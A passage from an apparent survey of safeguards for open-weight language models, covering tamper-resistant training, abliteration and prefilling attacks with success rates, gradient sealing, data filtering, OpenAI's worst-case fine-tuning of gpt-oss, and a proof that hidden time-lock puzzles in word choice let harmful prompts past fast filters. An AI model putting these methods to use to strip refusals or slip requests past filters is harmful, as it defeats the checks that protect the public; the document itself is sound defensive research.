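Booster, another defence that trains against simulated attacks, had some success against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After the researchers tuned its settings, it lowered the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence they tuned. The weak attack resembles what happens when a company fine-tunes a chatbot on customer messages and some abusive ones slip in, more than it resembles an attack by a determined criminal. Another defence, CRL, made no real difference against malicious attacks but lowered the average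 harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. A developer could reasonably use such methods to prevent accidents.

### Attacks without any training

TAR and SEAM are designed to resist an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Kuo and colleagues tried two older attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. One is abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the direction that Arditi and colleagues linked to refusal. The other is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. For three collections of harmful requests, the table gives the share that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered.

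| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary refusals | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Ordinary refusals | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | Ordinary refusals | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
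| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

Abliteration got past SEAM almost as easily as past ordinary refusals. Since the attacker never follows the harmful gradient, the model doesn't destroy itself.

The abliteration figures somewhat favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any of them answered it. With a single version, chosen beforehand using other requests, the rate for SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. With five versions, the HarmBench rate reached 90%.

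TAR looks much better in the table, but the result is doubtful. Even without an attack, the model with TAR answered more HarmBench requests than the model with ordinary refusals. The paper also gives two HarmBench figures for TAR after abliteration, 33% in the table and 77% elsewhere. TAR cut the model's general knowledge score from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM cut it only to 63.0%. Some of the requests may therefore have failed because the TAR model could no longer give a useful answer.

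Kuo and colleagues then used TAR's idea against abliteration. During training, they remove the refusal direction from a copy of the model and adjust the original so that the edited copy still fails to produce harmful answers. On a model with 1 billion parameters, this lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but the model began to refuse 11% of harmless requests. When they combined this method with TAR on the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning attacks succeeded 43% of the time and abliteration 67%.

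A developer could also train the model against a third and fourth attack, but the model would lose some ability each time. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resisting fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

### Slowing the attacker down

A developer might make every kind of fine-tuning slow instead of training a model against particular attacks. Rosati and other researchers take this approach in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (2025) and *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026). Kuo and colleagues class these methods among the defences that make an attacker's optimisation problem ill-conditioned, meaning that the error is far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

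An example with two weights shows why this slows training. Suppose the attacker's error is ½(x² + y²), and the attacker starts at x = 1, y = 1. The gradient is (x, y), so a single step of size 1 reaches the minimum at (0, 0). Suppose the developer then changes the model so that the error is ½(100x² + y²). The gradient becomes (100x, y), and with any step size above 0.02, x overshoots 0 by more each time. With a step size of 0.01, x reaches 0 in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step, so the attacker needs about 460 steps, instead of one, to bring y down to 0.01. If the developer can make this change without altering the model's answers, ordinary users won't notice it.

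But an attacker who has the weights can look for the distortion. Substituting u = 10x turns the error back into ½(u² + y²), and one step is enough again. A real model has billions of weights and no such simple formula, so finding the right correction may be hard. Still, common training programs adjust the step size for each weight separately, which undoes part of such a distortion even if the attacker doesn't understand it. The guarantee would have to cover attackers who rescale the problem. Slow training also hinders honest users who want to fine-tune the model.

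Gradient sealing, a newer method, is meant to block only what an attacker would want to teach the model. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that a model can perform badly on a subject and still learn it quickly. They applied several existing methods for suppressing knowledge to a small model that had never seen certain facts about 20 authors. They then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same authors. One of the methods did not stop the model from learning new answers, and a score for how much of the material it could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257.

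Language models contain many small gates. The simplest kind passes on positive numbers and outputs 0 for negative ones. If the input is 2, a slight change to the weights before the gate changes the output, so the gradient through the gate is not 0. If the input is −3, the output stays 0 whatever slight change the attacker makes. The gradient is then 0, so fine-tuning gets no information through that gate about how to adjust those weights.

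Li and colleagues first train a disposable copy of the model on sample texts from the forbidden subject to see which gates open most. They then return to the original weights and train those gates to receive strongly negative numbers for such texts, while also suppressing forbidden answers and preserving ordinary ability. In a preliminary experiment, the parts of the network that changed most in the disposable copy also tended to change most in a later attack with different texts. Blocking updates to the top 10% of them reduced what the model learned from the attack by 24%, and the model still learned the rest through other parts of the network. In tests of the full method on several model families, sealed models resisted fine-tuning better than models treated with knowledge-suppression methods.

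The mathematical argument for sealing covers one small training step, but an attacker can take thousands. Many current models also use smoother gates whose gradient for negative numbers is close to 0 but not exactly 0, so a patient attacker can still make some progress. The developer has to know the forbidden subject in advance and have sample texts for it. Because a seal only blocks gradients, it gives no obvious protection against direct edits to the weights, such as abliteration. Given what happened to TAR, sealing needs tests by outsiders who design attacks against it.

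### Resistance as a price

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, certifies some safes for 15 minutes against an expert with common burglary tools. Qi and colleagues suggest describing safeguards in the same way, with developers stating which kinds of tampering a model withstood and for how long instead of calling it "tamper-resistant" in general. If anyone can attack a model in private for as long as they like, the cost of a successful attack is a more useful measure than the time it takes.

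The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* tries to estimate the cost of breaking such safeguards. The most durable one it considers comes from filtering dangerous texts out of the training data. Models of about 7 billion parameters trained this way withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning using 300 million tokens. The post estimates that those steps cost about $200 and treats this as the price of breaking the safeguard, although the safeguard withstood them. At the same price per step, the 500 steps that TAR reliably resists would cost about $10. To achieve that resistance, TAR's developers simulated about 48,000 attack steps (750 attacks of 64 steps each).

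An attacker could train a similar model from scratch instead of breaking a safeguard, so there is no benefit in making the safeguard cost more to break than that training would. Training takes about the same amount of computing per token in both cases, so the $200 attack can be used to roughly estimate the cost of a new model. If a 7-billion-parameter model needs 1 trillion tokens of training, about 3,300 times as many as the attack used, it would cost about $670,000. The attack costs 0.03% of that, which leaves a lot of room for better safeguards, at least in theory. The true limit is probably lower, because an attacker who trains a model for one purpose can leave out much of the data that a general model needs.

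The ceiling is also falling. The post cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that each year the same money buys about 1.4 times as much computing, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3. Together, these gains make training to that level about 4.2 times cheaper each year, though the post warns that methods improve in jumps and may not keep improving at this rate.

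Suppose a developer wants breaking a safeguard to cost more than $10,000 for the next three years. If only hardware improves, the cost falls by a factor of 2.7 in that time, so breaking the safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 today. If methods improve as well, the cost falls by a factor of 74, so it would have to be about $740,000 today. An attacker could train the model from scratch for $670,000, so on the faster trend even a perfect safeguard on a model this small would miss the target.

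Larger models cost more to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced actors to misuse the biggest ones. The post relates the price of breaking a safeguard to the model's size with the formula

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)ᵏ,

where C is the price of breaking a safeguard on a model with N parameters, and C₀ is the known price for a model with N₀. If k is 1, a model 100 times as large costs 100 times as much to attack, and $200 for 7 billion parameters becomes $20,000 for 700 billion. If k is 0.5, it becomes only $2,000.

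Nobody had measured k when the post appeared, and it could be below 1. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, but larger models learn more from each example, so an attacker may need fewer steps. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned an undefended Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 64 harmful examples, and its harm score reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. They did not test a defended model of that size.

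The price of computing also leaves out the attacker's skill and time. Until recently, these may have been a bigger obstacle for many people than a few hundred dollars, but AI agents can now do much of the engineering. Only one attacker has to spend the money and time if that person shares the altered model, as happened with GLM-5.3.

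## Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Refusals, TAR and most other safeguards in the weights act on a model that has already learned the dangerous material, so an attacker only needs to regain access to it. A developer can instead remove texts on a dangerous subject from the training data, so the model never learns the subject. An attacker then has to find such texts and train the model on them.

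In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this on language models' knowledge of biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on complete data and some on filtered data. They then tried to teach the models trained on filtered data the knowledge they were missing.

### Screening half a billion documents

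The training data came to about 499 million documents, mostly web pages, with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions towards the end. Running even a small classifier on all of them takes a lot of computing power, so O'Brien and colleagues first screened them with a list of 6,178 terms. To make the list, they took papers on subjects close to biological weapons, which other researchers had collected for a test, and had a language model extract technical terms that rarely occur elsewhere. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went into the training data without further checks.

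A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then estimated the probability that each remaining document was dangerous. The researchers discarded any document with a probability above about 1%. The two stages together added less than 1% to the computing required for training.

In the strictest version, they left out the classifier and discarded everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the later material. In tests, the list caught 98% of dangerous documents. But on the more varied of two test sets, only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous, so this version also removed a lot of ordinary biology.

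### What the models no longer knew

The usual test of such knowledge uses multiple-choice questions with four answers, and a model can do well on it without any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The other hides the choices and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

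| Filtering | Choices shown | Choices hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with the classifier added for the later material | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden, and somewhat better when the choices were shown, perhaps because the wording still gave clues. Their average score on four common tests of general ability hardly changed.

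These models were weak to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it reached 50% on the original test, so filtering had little knowledge to remove. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic with a smaller effect. Filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shrank the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by 33%. If guessing scores 25%, for example, a model that scored 40% would fall to 35%.

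### Teaching the subject back

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the collected papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the models resisted throughout, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards.

The researchers also tried to teach the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This brought no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the model's score on the dangerous subject. They suspect that even wrong texts made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

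The strength of this resistance is debatable. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat 10,000 steps as the amount of training that restores the lost knowledge, not an amount that the models withstood. They estimate that one such attack costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run 100 could easily run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining good training texts. The papers and test questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous texts may be harder to assemble.

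That obstacle is much smaller for some biological models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of proteins, and left viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The gap grew with model size. But the removed sequences come from a public database, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79. Training that model had taken about 5.7 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter and token, and the fine-tuning took at most about 0.4% of that.

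The same results can be used to estimate k, the exponent in the Effective Altruism Forum post's formula for how the cost of breaking a safeguard grows with model size. Between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, a 20-fold increase, the computing needed to restore the lost performance rose between 32-fold and 83-fold. That gives a k of roughly 1.2 to 1.5, so restoring a model 100 times as large would take about 250 to 1,000 times as much computing. This is better news for developers than the post's pessimistic guess of 0.5. However, the estimate comes from protein models, and nobody has shown that chatbots with hundreds of billions of parameters follow the same trend.

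### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Developers have to filter data before training, and they may not want to train a finished model again. They can instead try to delete knowledge from the finished model, which is called unlearning, much as researchers have erased concepts from image generators. On an ordinary test, a model that has been through unlearning can look just like one that never knew the subject.

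A toy model with two weights shows how unlearning a fact differs from never learning it. Suppose the first weight stores the fact, the second lets it through, and the answer is their product. If the weights are 6 and 1, the answer is 6. Unlearning might change the second weight to 0, which makes the answer 0. Any training that pushes the second weight back to 1 restores the answer to 6, even if the training texts have nothing to do with the fact. In a model that never learned the fact, the first weight might be 0. Changing the second weight then has no effect, and only training on texts that contain the fact can raise the first weight to 6.

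Real models spread a fact over many weights, but unlearning often seems to fail in this way. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke the best unlearning methods, as did editing certain directions in the model's internal signals. They conclude that unlearning has obscured hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

*Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest earlier methods. Circuit breaking trains a finished model until its internal signals for texts on the forbidden subject point in a direction unrelated to the original one. Before any tampering, it did about as well as filtering, and slightly better when the model could see the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with biological threats. The knowledge quickly came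 back in the circuit-broken models but not in the filtered ones, which had never learned it.

### Models that can look things up

A filtered model can still use knowledge it lacks if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

Circuit breaking helped here because it also disturbs how the model processes such texts when a user supplies them. Models with both safeguards mostly failed the questions even when given the abstract. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

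This is the most serious objection to filtering, since many current models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. Their reply is convincing for a question with a one-line answer, but less convincing for a long project in which the model has to combine fifty papers that the person could not follow.

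A better reply is that searching also takes knowledge. Someone who has never baked bread can read the oven temperature off a recipe, but may not know what to look up if the loaf comes out flat. Casper and colleagues point out that experts search the web more effectively for answers in their own field than other people do, and that the same may be true of models. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models. Testing it would mean giving search tools to two models, one with knowledge of a subject and one without, and comparing them on complex, realistic tasks.

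The existing experiment cannot replace that test, because O'Brien and colleagues gave the model the right abstract and designed questions that a layperson could answer from it. Their result shows that a model lacking a fact can copy it from a supplied text. It does not show whether the model could find the right sources, detect conflicts between them or work out why an experiment failed, which are the abilities that would make it useful to a novice. Tse and colleagues observe that models that learn well from their prompts can regain removed knowledge that way, so the objection probably gets stronger as models improve.

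### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering works best when a danger depends on precise facts that appear in a recognisable group of texts. For example, a model cannot guess how a particular virus behaves, and most web pages don't mention it. A smaller group of texts isn't necessarily better, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and Casper and colleagues list niche scientific topics among the cases where it has not produced durable safeguards. This may be because a model can work out a missing detail from related information that remains in its training data.

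Attitudes are harder to filter out than facts, because a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. In some earlier tests they were even easier to trick with prompts. A model may need to have seen abuse to recognise and refuse it.

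Filtering is also a poor fit for hacking because a model that can find a flaw in a program in order to fix it can usually find one in order to exploit it, and both abilities grow out of general programming skill. A developer could leave out texts about attacks, but leaving out everything that helps with attacks would remove much of what makes the model useful. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence. Filtering the original texts would probably have done little to limit the hacking ability of a model like GLM-5.3, whose ability came with further training on long tasks.

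Even in biology, the same facts serve vaccine researchers and attackers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for filtering anyway, because safeguards added after training are so weak. It suggests that a company with a closed model could give the public a filtered version and trusted users an unfiltered one.

Training one large model for the public and another for trusted users is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that stores knowledge of each dangerous subject in a separate module. A developer could remove those modules before publishing the weights and keep them for trusted users. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing modules worked almost as well as filtering the training data. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not how well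 they performed real tasks. Anthropic, which took part in the work, has not used the method in its Claude models and warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

### Measuring the worst case before release

A developer that cannot be sure it has removed a danger can still find out how dangerous the model could become in an attacker's hands. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers usually report how often the released model refuses unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker will change the model first. OpenAI therefore made and tested its own harmful versions of the larger model, which has 120 billion parameters.

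The imagined attacker had skilled engineers, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find mistakes that another model had planted in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

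OpenAI rates a model's biology capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It compared the harmful versions with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below that level.

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with a browser. Training for hacking made hardly any difference. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it got hints.

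OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model did not reach High in either field even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly on these grounds.

The experiment also tested OpenAI's own data filtering, which had removed some hazardous texts and roughly halved several biology datasets. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, after training both to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on biology, so the filtering showed no clear benefit. Halving a dataset is much milder than the filtering O'Brien and colleagues did, since a model may still learn a fact that appears half as often in its training data.

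### How far to trust the result

The test's main strength is that OpenAI attacked its model with better training methods than almost any outsider had. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the training sets were small and the tools simple, and that they did not try putting the filtered texts back. They also left the competing open-weight models unmodified, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. This flaw therefore did not bias the test in favour of release.

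The comparison with other open models has a weakness that better experiments would not fix. If every developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of steps that each look harmless can lead to the release of a very dangerous model. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations done. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how the model scored but not what score would have stopped the release. METR worked under a confidentiality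 agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review.

The result also covers only what a strong attacker could do in mid-2025, and attackers can return to the same weights later with better methods.

OpenAI relied on the result again two months later. Its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) argues that the earlier worst-case findings also apply to the two classifiers, because they are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and their training added no biological or cybersecurity data. This is reasonable, since someone who wanted help with a weapon would gain little by starting from the classifier when the original model was already public. But the findings concern the harm a modified model could do, not how easily an attacker can get a dangerous request past the classifier, which the attacks in *Claudini* later did. The guide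 by Tse and colleagues is stricter and says developers should retest the affected parts after any material change to the data or to later training, instead of relying on an earlier assessment.

### What developers did in 2026

Many developers filter their training data in some way. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight models, and the makers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out large groups of viruses or viral proteins. Few companies describe their filters in enough detail for anyone to judge them. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much they had removed or whether the filtering had worked.

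The American company Reflection AI released Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company filtered out personal data and explicit content, but that filters for specific harms were still only planned. According to the report's summary, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. As Wallace and colleagues observed, such figures describe a model as released, not what somebody could turn it into.

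Published worst-case tests are rarer still. In a March 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues said they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Tse and colleagues, whose guide Z.ai helped to write, now call such tests a necessary step. The cost may deter smaller developers, but a cheaper version is possible. Anthropic's researchers spent about $4,400 removing GLM-5.3's refusals, and a developer that can afford to train a model of that size can afford to do the same and measure what the altered copy can do. Deciding beforehand which result would stop the release is harder.

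## A proof about prompt filters, and what secrets or locked hardware can add

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish can keep it on a server and put a filter in front of it. A successful attack on one filter doesn't show that a better filter would also fail. But in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used tools from cryptography to prove that for some models, no fast filter can stop every harmful prompt without also blocking harmless ones.

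### What the theorem covers

In the theorem, a prompt filter is any program that receives a user's prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. Its developer may train it by sending the model as many test prompts as they like, but the filter cannot use the model's weights while it runs. It must also accept nearly all harmless prompts, since otherwise it could reject everything.

Computer scientists normally call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The theorem concerns filters that are also much faster than the model. If the model takes t steps to produce a token, the filter must take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. For example, if t is a trillion and ε is 0.5, t^ε is a million.

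Two sources of prompts are computationally indistinguishable if no algorithm that runs within the time limit can guess noticeably better than chance which source a prompt came from. A slower algorithm may still be able to tell them apart.

The theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, such as ordinary users' questions. For each such source, there is a model that can be made to answer harmful requests by prompts from a second source, which no filter within the time limit can distinguish from the first. Such a filter has to let both kinds of prompt through or block both.

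### A message that takes time to open

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. A sender can make such a puzzle quickly, but everyone else needs a set amount of computing to solve it.

The sender multiplies two prime numbers, p and q, to get n, then picks a starting number r and a number of squarings t. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

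where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 6, so n is 77. Someone who doesn't know p and q has to square 2 six times, keeping the remainder each time. This gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16.

The sender can take a shortcut. Squaring 2 six times gives 2⁶⁴, and Euler's theorem lets the sender subtract (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60 from the exponent without changing the remainder. That leaves 2⁴, which is 16.

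Anyone can factor 77, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each. With primes of that size, the sender can set t to a billion and still find the solution in a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else needs a billion squarings. Extra computers hardly help, because each squaring uses the result of the previous one. The sender then uses the solution as the key to an encrypted message.

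### Hiding the puzzle in an ordinary prompt

A filter could easily block a prompt that was just a long random-looking number, so Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle in the choice of words.

A language model uses a random number to choose each next word. Suppose a program that imitates ordinary users has written "Write a poem about" and gives "rain", "snow", "wind" and "fog" a probability of 25% each. Two random bits are enough to choose the word: 00 for rain, 01 for snow, 10 for wind and 11 for fog. If the attacker replaces the random bits with two bits of the puzzle, anyone with the same program can read them back from the word. A long enough prompt can hold the whole puzzle and the encrypted request. The method also works when the probabilities are unequal, because it carries unused randomness over to the next word.

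The puzzle's bits look random to anyone who hasn't had time to solve it, so the prompts that carry them look like any others from the program. The model reads the bits back from every prompt, solves the puzzle and decrypts the message. If the result is a harmful request, the model answers it. An ordinary prompt almost always decrypts to nonsense, and the model then answers the prompt normally. A filter that could distinguish the two kinds of prompt in much less time than the puzzle takes to solve would have broken the puzzle.

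The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers have studied repeated squaring for decades without finding a general shortcut. The proof also assumes that harmless prompts vary enough to hold a puzzle, and that harmful requests are rare enough that an ordinary prompt won't decrypt to one by accident.

Ball and colleagues prove stronger versions of the result for a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. In that case, even a filter with more computing power than the model fails if it cannot break the encryption. Another version covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. The proof relies on hiding the signal in a watermark, a pattern in the choice of words, and assumes that the watermark survives the rewriting.

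### The separate result on answers

In the main proof, the model answers the hidden request in plain language, so an output filter that can recognise a harmful answer could still block it.

Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The model words its answer to hide a puzzle that is too hard for any efficient filter to solve. The theorem assumes that the answer's harm depends on the puzzle's contents and becomes apparent only in the outside world. Their more practical example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. A reader might not notice the harm until a company has carried out the plan.

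They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore has little bearing on answers that openly explain how to make a weapon, which most filters described so far are meant to catch.

### What it means for a real product

The theorem doesn't prove the result for every system of this kind, although Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) suggests it does. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, that it doesn't show that any given deployed model is open to such an attack. The proof builds a new model around an honest one and gives it a hidden routine for reading puzzles out of prompts, which an ordinary model doesn't have.

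Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. They also tested a simpler version of the idea, in which the model first has to decode a disguised request. In the 2026 version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain text and between 66% and 88% in five simple encodings. ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain text and at most 92% when the prompts were encoded.

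This experiment supports the idea that a model may be able to interpret text that its filter cannot, but it doesn't test the theorem. The encodings take almost no computing to undo, so an operator could add a program that decodes them before the filter runs. The encoded text also looks strange, unlike the prompts in the proof. To succeed, an attack must get past the filter and also get the model to comply. Ball and colleagues give only two examples of a model complying, both with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Quanta Magazine reports that, in related work, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues obtained forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

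The proof doesn't use the filter's weights. The same prompts get past every filter that is fast enough to fall under the theorem, so this attack is no harder against a secret filter than a published one.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe, and that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". The second claim goes further than their proof. If the model takes a trillion steps (t) and ε is 0.9, t^ε is about 63 billion, or 6% of the model's steps, so the theorem wouldn't cover a filter that used a tenth of the model's computing. A stronger assumption about the puzzles might close that gap. But even matching the model's resources may not be enough, because, as Marinov and Fitzgerald observe, an equally powerful filter might have its own weaknesses, and somebody would have to make sure it was safe.

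The best reply to the first claim is that an operator has to guard only one model, not every possible model. A developer that trained its model honestly has good reason to think it contains no puzzle-solving routine. If an attacker asks the model to run a program that solves a puzzle, that request passes through the filter, which can block it. The theorem is more worrying for an operator that downloads an altered model and relies on a filter to make it safe, because whoever altered the model could have added such a routine.

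The proof also leaves room for a check inside the model. The model in the proof must decrypt a hidden request before answering it, so a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals might find the request without solving the puzzle again. This fits Ball and colleagues' view that safety needs access to the model's internals, but suggests that such a check could take little compute. Like any separate filter, it would protect only a hosted model.

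### Random choices at run time

A secret could still help against the gradient attacks described earlier, which do use the filter's weights. To satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, the secret has to be something the attacker lacks even after obtaining everything else. One candidate is a new random choice the server makes for each request.

Suppose an operator publishes four classifiers and picks one at random for each attempt, so the attacker can inspect all four but doesn't know which will be used. An input that gets past three of them succeeds 75% of the time, and trying it twice gives a 94% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also average the gradients of all four to search for an input that gets past every one. In 2018, researchers broke several randomised image classifiers by averaging gradients this way.

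Random selection adds little work beyond training and storing the extra classifiers, and everything can remain public. But an operator with enough compute is better off running all four on every request, since the fourth classifier would then block the input every time. Running all four does cause more false alarms. With random selection, the service may refuse an honest user's harmless question and accept it a minute later. The theorem also still applies to random selection, because it covers fast filters that make random choices.

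### A check that stays on a server

A developer could publish a model that contacts a server for approval before it answers, but anyone with the weights can run the model without making that call. To enforce the check, the server has to hold something the model needs to run, which in practice means some or all of the weights.

If the whole model stays on the server, the attacker can only send prompts and see answers. The operator can change the filter, limit queries and ban accounts. This is the most practical option, but STACK and the imitations that Yao and colleagues trained show that attackers can make progress without a copy of the filter.

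A model hosted on the operator's server isn't an open-weight release. The operator has to pay for every query, and users have to send their text to the server and can't use the model when their connection fails. Tse and colleagues describe intermediate options, such as downloads for approved users or access for vetted researchers, which preserve some of the benefits of open release. But an approved user who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and pass the model on.

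### Program obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but is much harder to understand. Ideally, someone who holds the rewritten program learns nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running it. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. A weaker form guarantees only that two programs with the same size and behaviour become indistinguishable after rewriting. It seems possible in theory, but the known methods are far too slow for a large neural network.

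Even perfect obfuscation would leave the attacker with a working copy of the filter to query in private, without limits. Three queries were enough to reveal the weights of the toy filter at the start, so obfuscation would not hide them. Revealing a neural network's weights would take many more queries.

If the filter is separate, the attacker could also run the model without it, with no need to understand how the filter works. To prevent this, the developer would have to obfuscate the model and filter together as a single program. Users could download that program but couldn't inspect or fine-tune it, so it would no longer be an open-weight model in any useful sense.

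Cheaper kinds of concealment have a poor record, as Stable Diffusion's disguised list of concepts and Apple's encrypted filter rules showed.

### Weights that only a locked chip can read

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the chip protects from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the chip encrypts the protected memory with keys the rest of the system never has. The chip also measures the software that starts there and signs the result with a key that others can trace to the manufacturer. This signed report, called an attestation, lets someone check remotely what software is running.

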